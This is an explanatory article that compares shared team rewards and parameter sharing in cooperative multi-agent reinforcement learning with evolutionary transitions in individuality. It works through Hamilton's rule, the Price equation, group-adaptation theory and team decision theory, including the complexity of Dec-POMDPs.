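# Shared team rewards and parameter sharing in multi-agent training, compared with evolutionary transitions in individuality

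## What are a transition in individuality and a jointly trained team?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn, by trial and reward, to do a task together. The agents may be robots in a swarm, players in a video game or language models that divide up work. Engineers often give all the agents one reward based on how the group did, and often run them all on the same neural-network weights.

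In an evolutionary transition in individuality, organisms that once lived and reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger organism. This has happened several times in the history of life, as when single cells evolved into multicellular bodies and solitary insects into colonies. Biologists explain these transitions largely by kinship among the parts and by the parts being able to leave descendants only through the group.

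The resemblance raises the question of whether the trained group is many agents that happen to cooperate or something closer to one agent with many bodies, much as a person is closer to one organism than to trillions of cells. Answering it takes some knowledge of both fields.

### Cells into bodies, insects into colonies

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea of major evolutionary transitions in the 1990s. Their list, as given in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, ran from the first chromosomes to human societies. In most of these transitions, things that had been able to replicate on their own became able to replicate only inside a larger unit. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, kept only the events that produced a new kind of individual, and so dropped the genetic code, sex and language. They required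 that the parts depend on one another to reproduce, and that conflict among them be slight enough to treat the whole as a single organism.

An animal's body meets both conditions. A liver cell does not leave to start a line of free-living cells, and copies of its genes reach the next generation only if the body produces eggs or sperm. Colonies of higher termites also meet both conditions, because the queen can no longer feed or rear her own young and her workers can no longer reproduce.

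Some cooperative groups show why West and colleagues require both negligible conflict and mutual dependence. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* can live alone for many generations and gather into a multicellular stalk only in hard times, when some of them cheat. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but a queen can still breed without her helpers. In *Melipona* bees, colony members need one another, but between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony can use.

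Bodies and termite colonies evolved from families, but other transitions joined unrelated partners. For example, the cells of animals and plants descend from a merger between two quite different microbes, one of which became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies its energy. The evolutionary biologist David Queller called transitions between relatives fraternal and those between unrelated partners egalitarian. Partners in an egalitarian transition bring different abilities from the start, whereas relatives begin alike and have to become different. Agents that run on one set of weights also begin alike, so fraternal transitions are the natural comparison for them.

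### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

A worker ant that raises her mother's brood and has none of her own looks like something natural selection should have removed. The biologist William Hamilton explained why it did not. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that causes its bearer to help relatives can spread through them. Relatedness, which biologists write as *r*, is the weight that a partner's reproductive success gets relative to one's own. It averages 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins, and it is 1 between members of a clone. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a costly act of help when

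*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the number of additional offspring the partner has because of the help and *c* is the number the helper loses. Suppose the help costs one offspring and brings the partner three. Between siblings *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the habit of helping spreads. Between cousins it is 0.375, and the habit dies out. Between clones the rule shrinks to *b* > *c*, so selection favours any act that adds more to the partner's offspring than it takes from the helper's.

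Researchers have tested Hamilton's rule with simulated robots, whose relatedness they can set exactly. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that the altruism of foraging robots depended on relatedness, costs and benefits. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes an experiment in which populations of 100 robots evolved for 500 generations. Ten runs paired each robot with a clone, and ten paired it with a random partner. The clones came to help each other at a high rate. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, the robots became good foragers but helped less often than expected by chance.

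Natural selection favours helping when Hamilton's rule is satisfied, but members of a group can help one another and still come into conflict. Biologists recognise two ways that members' interests come to coincide.

One is clonality, the genetic identity of all members. A body is clonal because it grows from a single cell. Relatedness is then 1 throughout, so a cell's genes are passed on equally well whether that cell or its neighbour supplies the egg. Insect families can come close without being clones. When a colony has one mother and one father for life, a worker is related by 1/2 to a new sibling and by 1/2 to a child of her own, so raising either passes on her genes equally well. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, warns that this equality applies only to whether a worker should stay and help. Such a family can still be in conflict over who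 replaces the founding queen, while the cells of a clone have no genetic conflict.

The other route is to repress competition inside the group so that cheating doesn't benefit the cheat. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males. Other workers destroy these eggs so thoroughly that a worker gains nothing by laying them.

Biologists disagree about how much repression has mattered. West and colleagues think it played a limited part in transitions within a species, with policing in bees, ants and wasps as the main exception. Jacobus Boomsma goes further and thinks conflict and its resolution played a minimal role at the origin of any transition. Bourke agrees with him about bodies but not colonies. All of them accept that genetic identity removes conflict if nothing else interferes, and the formal theory of group adaptation specifies when a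 group without conflict counts as a single maximising agent.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on the network's weights, written θ. The return, *G*, is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts θ to increase the average return.

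The difficulty is that the return depends on the world as well as on the policy, and the agent usually has no equations for the world. The policy-gradient method gets round this with a short piece of algebra. The probability of a whole sequence of events is a product: the policy's probability for each action, times the world's probability for each consequence. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the world's terms in that sum do not contain θ, so they vanish when one differentiates with respect to θ. What remains is

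$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, *a* the action taken at step *t* and *s* the situation at that step. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient of log π makes the action more probable. The simplest algorithm built on the formula, REINFORCE, runs the agent once, records what it did, and moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a positive return therefore raises the probability of the action and a negative return lowers it.

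Suppose a policy has one weight, which the logistic function turns into the probability of going left, and that probability starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a left turn followed by a return of +1 raises the probability to about 0.512. A return of −1 lowers it to about 0.488, and a return of +10 raises it to about 0.62. If all returns are positive, every action the agent tries becomes more probable, and the good ones only gain faster. Engineers therefore usually subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the ordinary return. The baseline is already part of the full name that REINFORCE abbreviates, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out.

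According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the full-return version of the method reinforces every action in an episode in proportion to the same return, including actions that contributed nothing to it. Over many episodes, the reinforcement of these useless actions averages out, since they occur about as often in episodes with bad returns as in those with good ones.

### One reward, one network, one period of joint training

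*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an arena with ten wheeled robots the size of sugar cubes, small tokens that one robot can push, and large tokens that need at least two. A small token that reaches the white wall earns one point for the robot that pushed it. A large token earns one point for every robot in the group. The experimenters used the points as evolutionary fitness, but the same scheme would serve as a reward in training a team.

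The point for a small token is an own reward, which depends on what one member achieved and goes only to that member. The point for a large token is a common team reward, a single number that depends on the team's joint behaviour and goes unchanged to every member. If two robots push a large token, all ten receive the point. If one of the ten spent the episode stuck in a corner, REINFORCE would still make whatever it was doing slightly more probable. Working out how much each member contributed is the problem of credit assignment, and a common team reward makes it harder because credit for one number must be divided among many members as well as many moments.

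The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by a set of agents, the possible states of the world, each agent's actions and observations, the probabilities that connect them, and a single reward function that depends on the state and all the agents' actions together. The single reward makes the problem cooperative, and control is decentralised because each agent acts on its own partial view.

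Parameter sharing means that all members use one set of network weights. In the arena, the engineers would load the same network onto all ten robots. The robots would still behave differently because their sensors would detect different things, such as a token in front of one and a wall in front of another. After an episode, the engineers would use the experience of all ten robots to make one update to the network, then copy the updated network to each robot.

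The common reward and the common weights enter the gradient formula separately. Each member chooses its action separately, given what it has observed, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the members' probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum over members. With a common team reward, the same *G* multiplies every member's term. With parameter sharing, every member's term contains the same θ. An engineer can choose either without the other. For example, ten different networks can train on one reward, and ten copies of one network can train on ten private rewards.

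In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents learn with the help of information that they lack when they later act. Suppose the robots learn in a simulator. The training program can use the positions of every robot and token to estimate how promising the whole situation is and correct each robot accordingly. After training, each robot acts only on its own sensors, most of which reach no further than three centimetres. Amato traces the idea back to the economics of team decisions in the 1950s and notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He includes any use of information or coordination that is available during learning but not afterwards, which makes parameter sharing one form of centralised training.

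### The proposed counterparts

Several research groups have drawn parts of this comparison. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) observed that cooperation in multi-agent training is usually complete within a team and absent outside it, while cooperation in nature varies with kinship. They gave each simulated agent a genome and a reward equal to the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself. Agents with identical genomes therefore had every reason to cooperate fully. In one environment, old, infertile agents stopped fighting back when younger relatives killed them and took their food.

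*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) makes the link to Hamilton's rule explicit. Each agent received its own payoff plus the payoffs of the others, weighted by the share of genes they had in common. In prisoner's dilemmas among 64 agents, the agents cooperated with a partner when their genetic similarity exceeded *c*/*b*, as the rule predicts, and without the weighting they all defected. Setting the similarity to 1 for every pair would give each agent the sum of everyone's payoffs, which is a shared team reward. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the rule more loosely to engineered systems, measuring relatedness by tasks and goals.

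The comparison for parameter sharing comes from robotics. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, describe treating a swarm as a population of clones with one set of control parameters. This turns what looked like a collective decision problem into an ordinary optimisation problem with one thing to optimise. They use ants and termites to illustrate how far an individual's fitness can depend on its colony's.

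These papers treat kinship differently. In the work of Abrantes and colleagues and of Rosseau and colleagues, the genome is a label that determines whose payoffs an agent receives, and it does not encode the agent's policy. In the swarm of clones, the members share the policy itself. Genetically identical cells in a body carry the same instructions and also gain equally from the body's offspring. Training separates shared instructions from shared payoffs, so the table gives them separate rows.

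The third row is more of an extrapolation. In many bodies the germ cells, which become eggs and sperm, are a separate line from the soma, the cells that do everything else and leave no descendants. Some volvocine algae have a similar division, with large cells that reproduce and small ones that beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat. Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, saw a reproductive division of labour evolve among self-copying computer programs. Those programs underwent selection, however, rather than training on a reward. Trained agents with the same weights can also settle into lasting roles, and Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, discuss specialisation in both settings in general terms.

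| In a jointly trained team | In a transition in individuality | Proposed likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Common team reward | Shared reproductive fate | A part does well only if the whole does |
| Parameter sharing | Clonality | All parts carry the same instructions |
| Role specialisation | Germ–soma division | Like parts come to do lastingly different work |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution | No obvious counterpart | |

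Each pairing is a hypothesis, and there is reason to doubt all of them. An equally shared reward may teach the members very little about what to do. Identical weights determine how agents behave in a given situation, but not whose success counts for them. A robot that specialises in pushing gives up no offspring, because it cannot reproduce. An earlier attempt at the comparison, *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), ran into a similar mismatch. Its model drew on multilevel selection theory, and groups of agents learned from a common reward network. But the agents' policies kept moving from one reward network to another, whereas a cell stays in its body.

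The last row has no entry because evolution has no trainer. Nothing in the history of multicellular life had access to every cell's circumstances, used that information to correct each cell, and was then removed. Selection among bodies responds to how well all the cells did together, but that corresponds to the common team reward.

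## When can a biological group be treated as a single maximising agent?

West and colleagues count a group as a new individual when its parts depend on one another and have little conflict. Those conditions describe the parts and don't settle whether the whole behaves as if it has an aim. Biologists had long called insect colonies superorganisms, meaning groups with adaptations of their own, but had no agreed test for when the word applied. Gardner and Grafen (2009) proposed one in *Capturing the superorganism*.

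They distinguish group selection from group adaptation. Group selection is a change in gene frequencies that happens because some groups leave more offspring than others. Group adaptation occurs when natural selection shapes a group's traits as if to maximise something for the group. They argue that group selection can lead to group adaptation, but only under special conditions.

### The Price equation and two populations of altruists

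The arithmetic comes from an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Give each individual a gene value *p*, which in the simplest case is 1 if it carries the gene of interest and 0 if it does not. Let *w* be its expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If differences in reproduction are the only systematic cause of genetic change, the average gene value changes in one generation by

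$$\Delta \bar{p} = \mathrm{cov}_I(w_i, p_i) + \mathrm{E}_I\big[\mathrm{cov}_J(w_{ij}, p_{ij})\big].$$

Here *i* labels groups, *j* labels the members of a group, and *w*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are group averages. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive when high values of one go with high values of the other. The first term is between-group selection, and the second is within-group selection averaged over all groups.

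Suppose every individual has 2 offspring by default. An altruist gives up 1 and adds 0.5 to each member of its group of four, including itself.

| Group | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish member | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 altruists, 1 selfish | 2.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1 altruist, 3 selfish | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 4 altruists | 3 | – | 12 |
| 4 selfish | – | 2 | 8 |

Take a population made up of the two mixed groups, so that altruists are 50 per cent of it. The altruists leave 7.5 + 1.5 = 9 offspring and the selfish members leave 3.5 + 7.5 = 11, so altruists fall to 45 per cent. The Price equation splits this change of −0.05 into a between-group term and a within-group term. The between-group term is the between-group covariance divided by the average of 2.5 offspring, and it is +0.025 because the group with more altruists has more offspring. The within-group term is −0.075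 because a selfish member has one more offspring than an altruist in the same group. Selection between groups therefore favours altruism, but selection within groups against it is stronger.

If the same eight individuals instead form one group of altruists and one of selfish members, the altruists leave 12 of the 20 offspring and their share rises to 60 per cent. The between-group term is +0.10, and the within-group term is zero because neither group contains variation.

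Hamilton's rule gives the same results. An altruist's net cost is 0.5 and the other three members gain 1.5 in total, so relatedness must exceed 1/3 for altruism to be favoured. Relatedness is 0 in the mixed groups, where altruists and selfish members are equally likely to have altruistic companions, and 1 in the sorted groups. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that kin selection and group selection are in general two ways of dividing up the same process.

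### The group as maximising agent

Gardner and Grafen borrowed the optimisation programme from economics to define what it would mean for a group to maximise something. The programme consists of a strategy, a set of available strategies, and an objective function that scores each one. In their "group as maximising agent" analogy, the agent is the group, its strategy is its phenotype (its form and behaviour), its available strategies are all the phenotypes a group could have, and its objective is its expected reproductive success. The programme specifies a goal but does not imply that any agent reaches it.

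Anyone can describe any group as a single maximising agent, so the description needs justification. Gardner and Grafen required it to match the effect of selection on gene frequencies in six respects. They took these from Grafen's earlier work, where he used them to justify the usual view that a single organism maximises its inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is the organism's effect on its own and its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

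| Correspondence | Clonal groups | Full repression of competition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| II. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| III. If all groups are equally suboptimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails |
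| IV. If all groups are equally suboptimal, some rare new variant can spread | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| V. If groups differ in fitness, each gene's change is its covariance with group fitness | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| VI. If no gene is changing and no variant could spread, every group is optimal | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The altruists show these failures. The best possible group is all altruists, with 3 offspring each. If every group is like this and one member mutates to selfishness, the mutant has 3.5 offspring and its gene spreads, contradicting II. If everyone is selfish and one member mutates to altruism, the mutant has 1.5 offspring while members of other groups have 2, so its gene disappears, contradicting IV. The all-selfish population is therefore stable but suboptimal, which contradicts VI. Groups with two altruists and two selfish members all do equally well, yet altruists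 fall from 50 to 40 per cent in one generation, contradicting III. In the mixed population of the worked example, predicting from group fitness alone would give a rise of 2.5 points, but the actual change is a fall of 5, which contradicts V.

Clonality prevents these failures. When all four members of a group are copies of one founder, they all carry the founder's mutations. Altruistic groups then have 3 offspring per member and selfish groups have 2, so a selfish mutant clone dies out among altruists and an altruistic one spreads in a selfish population. Selection cannot act within a group because its members do not differ genetically.

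Under full repression of competition, group members may differ genetically, but they all have the same expected reproductive success. If some mechanism shared each mixed group's offspring equally among its members, members of the better group would have 2.75 each and members of the worse group 2.25. Altruists would rise from 50 to 52.5 per cent, which is the between-group effect alone. Some members can still be sterile workers, because only expected success has to be equal. IV fails here because an improvement may need several members to carry the new gene. A rare mutant will usually be the only one in its group, so the right combination may never come together. This problem doesn't arise in a clonal group, because all its members carry the same genes.

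Gardner and Grafen conclude from this that a major transition has occurred to the extent that the analogy matches the gene dynamics. In their view, sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism, since a clonal group can qualify without them and sterile workers can still fight over the colony's sex ratio. Gardner and Grafen also argue that policing is not a group adaptation, because the group is not an agent until policing or clonality has removed the conflict within it. They explain honeybee policing by the interests of individual workers.

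They admit that no real species has exactly zero selection within groups, and suggest using the analogy where such selection is negligible, as it nearly is in honeybee colonies. They also leave open whether a different objective function, a group version of inclusive fitness, could make the analogy work for groups with internal competition.

### Two readings of "no scope for selection"

Correspondences I and III involve the claim that there is no scope for selection. In *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha and Paternotte (2012) distinguish two readings of this claim. On the "actual" reading, no gene now present in the population will change in frequency. On the "possible" reading, no gene would change in frequency however it were distributed among the individuals.

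The choice affects which kind of group better qualifies as a single agent. Suppose one member of a clonal group receives more help than the others and leaves more offspring. No actual gene changes in frequency within the group, because all the members carry the same genes. But a neutral mutation in the favoured member would become more common. On the possible reading, clonal groups therefore fail I and III unless their members also have equal expected fitness, while groups with repressed competition pass everything.

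On the actual reading, the ranking reverses. Okasha and Paternotte imagine competitively repressed groups of three kinds, AAAA, BBBB and AABB, in which the mixed kind has the highest fitness and the two pure kinds have equal fitness. If the two pure kinds are equally numerous, the frequencies of A and B do not change, even though the groups differ in fitness. This violates V, and it cannot happen in clonal groups as long as a group's genes determine its fitness.

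Okasha and Paternotte do not choose between the readings, but they prove that on the possible reading, the correspondences all hold if and only if members of the same group have equal fitness. This strengthens the original result, because Gardner and Grafen had shown only that their proofs failed when selection acted within groups. Okasha and Paternotte also doubt that repressed groups fail IV. Grafen's proof for single organisms assumes that mutation can produce any phenotype, even one that needs several simultaneous changes, and one could assume the same for groups.

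Their other concern goes back to the biologist George Williams, who argued in 1966 that a herd of fast deer need not be adapted for speed as a herd. If each deer's survival depends only on its own speed, the herd's success is a side effect. Clonal groups of aphids that never interact could also satisfy all the correspondences by accident.

Contextual analysis can often detect the difference. It is a regression that estimates how much an individual's fitness depends on its own genes and how much on its group's. For the altruists, fitness is 2 − *p* + 2*P*, where *P* is the share of altruists in the group. In the mixed population, contextual analysis divides the fall of 5 points into +5 for group effects and −10 for individual effects, compared with +2.5 and −7.5 under the Price equation. For running speed, the group effect would be zero.

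The regression cannot separate the two effects when members are identical, so Okasha and Paternotte propose imagining some genetic variation within each group and checking whether an individual's own gene then affects its fitness. If it does not, the correspondences hold for the right reason. Groups with a mechanism for equalising success pass this test. The all-altruist group in the worked example fails because an altruist's own gene still reduces its number of offspring by 1, even though clonality kept this loss from having any evolutionary consequence.

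### Sober and Wilson's objections, and Clarke's diagnosis

Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, defend a principle they attribute to Williams, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. They agree that group selection is not enough for group adaptation, because selfishness can take over even when between-group selection favours altruism.

Sober and Wilson object mainly to how Gardner and Grafen treat individuals. Gardner and Grafen count the individual as a unit of adaptation in every case, because individuals should maximise inclusive fitness whatever the balance of selection. In the sorted population, altruism would then be an individual adaptation even though all selection is between groups. Sober and Wilson find it unjustified that the label "individual adaptation" always applies while "group adaptation" almost never does.

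Sober and Wilson also reject the demand that within-group selection be zero. They would call a trait a group adaptation if it evolved because group selection dominated. The two sides disagree about intermediate cases. If relatedness in the worked example stayed at 1/2, altruism would spread through the whole population, although selfish members would out-reproduce altruists in every mixed group. Sober and Wilson would call this a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen would say that the outcome is optimal for the group, but that selection did not produce it by maximising group fitness. On policing, Sober and Wilson reply that punishing cheats can evolve by group selection before any superorganism exists.

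In *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke concluded that neither Gardner and Grafen nor Sober and Wilson had made the logical mistakes the other pair alleged. Gardner and Grafen appear to contradict themselves when they say that group adaptation requires no selection among individuals, but that individuals are always adapted. The contradiction disappears if "selection among individuals" means competition within a group in the first claim and competition across the whole population in the second, though Clarke notes that they never state this change of meaning. Sober and Wilson avoid the alleged paradox about policing, but they must allow groups to have adaptations without being organisms.

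Clarke traces the disagreement to a difference in aims. Gardner and Grafen want to explain why the parts of an organism seem designed for one purpose, so they apply the term "adaptation" only to units without internal conflict. Sober and Wilson want a vocabulary for traits that selection pulls in opposite directions at different levels. Clarke thinks no fact can settle which concept of adaptation to use. But whether a group contains conflict is a matter of fact that biologists can't ignore. If it contains none, they can count the group as one unit, as when they count a pig instead of its cells, and still predict the same evolutionary changes.

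That is the sense of "single agent" that matters for a trained team, and the strict standard is the useful one for it. Sober and Wilson's threshold would count a team as a single agent even if its members still competed, and whether they compete is the open question about trained teams.

### Colonies with queens and workers

Gardner and Grafen assumed that the members of a group were interchangeable when counted at the start of each generation, but the insect colonies that inspired the word superorganism have queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the theory to these colonies. Its model colony has one queen, who does all the reproducing, and a fixed number of workers. The model therefore rules out selection within colonies, and whether a gene is passed on depends on the queen's copies of it.

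They considered colonies whose phenotype is determined by the queen's genes alone, the workers' genes alone, or both. All six correspondences hold in each case. But when workers' genes have an influence, correspondence V holds only trivially unless the workers' relatedness to the queen is positive, however low. A worker's gene might greatly improve the colony, but if the queen has no copies of it, selection cannot make it more common.

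Clonality stops competition inside a group and also ensures that the genes shaping the group's behaviour are among those the group passes on. Where sterility stops the competition, slight kinship is enough to ensure that the group passes on those genes. Twyman and Gardner use this to explain why queens in many established insect societies came to mate with several males, which lowers relatedness in the colony but can still evolve if it makes the colony more productive.

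They also tested for IV by introducing a complete variant colony, as if it had migrated in, whereas the earlier model introduced rare variant individuals. They suggest that this change would also restore IV for groups with repressed competition. The two approaches assume different sources of new variation, and neither is simply correct.

The extension applies only to colonies in which a single queen does all the reproducing, and these occur only in some stingless bees and ants. If workers can lay eggs, or several queens share a nest, selection acts within the colony and all six correspondences fail. The theory also assumes a strict division of reproduction and does not explain how that division evolved.

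### What a trained team would have to satisfy

The theorem would apply most directly to a population of teams from which engineers breed new teams. It would then require the following.

- A team's expected number of copies in the next generation rises with its expected return, and differences in copying are the only systematic cause of change in the weights.
- Selection does not act within teams. Either all members of a team run the same weights, or all members' weights have the same expected number of copies.
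- The members' weights determine the team's joint behaviour, and a team's return does not depend on what other teams do.
- Whenever a better joint behaviour exists, variation can produce it whole. Under parameter sharing, some single set of weights must yield the best joint behaviour when every member runs it. Otherwise, complete variant teams must be able to appear.
- If some members leave no copies, the weights that guide them must be correlated with the weights that do get copied.

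On a reading that Okasha and Paternotte consider possible, the requirement of no selection within teams means that every member must have equal expected success, so shared weights are not enough.

Most cooperative training, however, adjusts one team's weights by gradient steps and involves no reproduction. The mathematics is still close to that of natural selection. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Lande's equation, a standard formula for how the average trait in a population evolves, is literally gradient ascent. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the Price equation to describe both learning algorithms and natural selection.

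The split into two levels also works for the policy gradient. Let *G*ᵢⱼ be the return of member *j* in attempt *i*, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be the sum of the gradients of log π over that member's actions, as in the policy-gradient formula. The average of *s* over the policy's own behaviour is zero, so the average of *G* times *s* is a covariance. With parameter sharing, one can divide it as Price did:

$$\mathrm{E}[G s] = \mathrm{cov}_I(G_i, s_i) + \mathrm{E}_I\big[\mathrm{cov}_J(G_{ij}, s_{ij})\big].$$

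Here the attempt corresponds to the group, the member's behaviour to the individual, and the return to fitness. Under a common team reward, every member has the same return in a given attempt, so the second term is exactly zero, which corresponds to full repression of competition. With individual rewards, the term is generally not zero even when members share identical weights, because members in different situations act differently and earn different amounts. Training then also reinforces whatever earned one member more than its team-mates.

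So a common team reward meets the condition of no selection within the team, but parameter sharing without a common reward does not. The gradient version of the theorem also requires that training never settle short of the best joint policy, which a common reward does not ensure. If reaching the better policy requires two members to change together, and either one changing alone would lower the return, every small step can appear to make things worse. IV fails here for the same reason that it fails in groups with repressed competition, where the mutant that could have improved the group has no partner.

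## What does an identical payoff guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Long before anyone trained artificial teams, economists had a theory of organisations whose members all want the same thing. They used it to study teams that get stuck because two members would have to change together to improve the result.

### Team theory

*Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) starts from a particularly simple form of organisation. In 1972, Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). The economist Theodore Groves pointed out that standard team theory has no incentive problem because team members have no conflict of interest. The theory studies what members should do when they know different things.

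In a team problem, the environment is in some state that the members do not fully know. The information structure specifies what each member learns about that state, and a decision rule gives the member an action for everything it might learn. The state and all the members' decisions produce one payoff, and an organiser looks for the decision rules that maximise the expected payoff under that information structure.

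Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, modelled factory managers who depend on one scarce resource. In a simplified version, two factories share 10 tonnes of steel, which a resource manager divides between them. A factory with *K* tonnes makes 2*μK* − *K*² units, where its productivity *μ* is equally likely to be 6 or 8 and only its own manager observes it. If the managers can't communicate, the best rule is 5 tonnes each, and total output averages 90 units. If the factory managers report their productivity, the resource manager can send 6 tonnes to the better factory and 4 to the other when their productivities differ. This raises output from 90 to 92 in those cases, which occur half the time, so the average rises to 91 and the value of communication is 1 unit.

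In the full model, each factory manager also makes a local decision, such as a choice of technique, and the best choice depends on how much steel arrives. Groves and Radner compared several patterns of communication. In one, the resource manager announces a price and each factory manager replies with the amount the factory would demand at that price. This single exchange gave the same expected output as having the factory managers send the resource manager everything they knew. Complete communication among all the managers did better, but its advantage stayed below a fixed limit however many factories there were. The value of the price exchange, meanwhile, kept growing with the number of factories. The exact results depend on quadratic production functions like the one above.

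Groves and Radner did not ask what would induce the managers to follow the rules. They pictured a systems engineer who programs computers with limited communication between them to maximise the output of the whole system. An engineer who trains a cooperative team is in much the same position, except that the decision rules come from training instead of algebra.

### Team optima and person-by-person optima

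Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, define two kinds of optimum. A team optimum is the best joint policy available under the information structure. A person-by-person optimum is a joint policy that no member can improve by changing only its own policy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

An identical payoff guarantees that every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, because any member who could gain by changing policy alone would also raise the team's payoff. It also guarantees that members who take turns improving their own policies never return to an earlier joint policy, since each improvement raises the shared payoff. If the number of joint policies is finite, the process must therefore stop, and it stops at a person-by-person optimum. Players with opposed payoffs can cycle forever,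 as when one wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by differing.

In 1962, Radner published conditions under which a person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum. The team must be static, so no member's decision affects what another member observes. The team's cost must be a convex and differentiable function of the decisions, meaning it is bowl-shaped and has no kinks. Suppose that, given what each member observes, a small change in its own decision has no first-order effect on the expected cost. Because the cost is differentiable, the first-order effect of a small joint change is the sum of the effects of the individual changes, which is zero. The expected cost is therefore flat in every direction at that point, and a convex function that is flat at a point has its minimum there. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*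 (2018), Radner's version also required a technical assumption that excluded some applications, and later work relaxed it.

The requirement that the cost have no kinks matters. Suppose two porters carrying a sofa should each move forward one metre, and the cost is the distance each still has to go plus twice the gap between them. If one porter moves a metre alone, the cost rises from 2 to 3, and a shorter step also raises it. Standing still is therefore a person-by-person optimum, even though the cost would be 0 if both moved the full metre. This cost is convex but has a kink where the porters are level. If it were instead the sum of the squared remaining distances plus twice the squared gap, one porter could lower it by moving a third of a metre, the other could lower it further by following, and by taking turns they would approach the one-metre mark.

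Most trained teams fall outside Radner's conditions. Their members often choose among a few discrete actions, to which the calculus doesn't apply. They also act repeatedly and observe the results of what others did, which makes the team dynamic and lets an action also serve as a signal. Yüksel and Saldi describe convexity as difficult to establish in general. Even for static teams, finding the best rules is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that works for all of them is very unlikely. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits this result to Tsitsiklis and Athans and contrasts it with the case of Gaussian variables and quadratic costs, where some optimal rules are linear.

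The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen modeled these problems by treating each decision as made by a separate decision maker who acts only once. A person with perfect memory who acts ten times counts as a team of ten with one payoff. This team differs from other teams that share a payoff only in that each member knows everything the earlier members knew.

### Planning when each member sees only part

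The Dec-POMDP extends the team problem over time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) gives a version in which *m* members act for a fixed number of steps *T*, the horizon. Their joint action in state *s* determines the expected team reward *R*(*s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ) and the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ) of each next state *s*′. Each member then receives its own observation. The joint action and the new state determine the probability *O*(*o*¹, …, *o*ᵐ | *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ, *s*′) of each combination of observations.

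A member's policy maps the history of its own observations to an action. The planner has to determine whether any joint policy reaches a given expected total reward.

The difficulty of this question depends on how many agents there are and how much of the state each one sees. For one agent that sees the whole state, a computer can answer it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For one agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents who each have a partial view, the problem is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). Problems in this class have solutions that a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any of them. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and any algorithm will most likely take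 doubly exponential time in the worst case.

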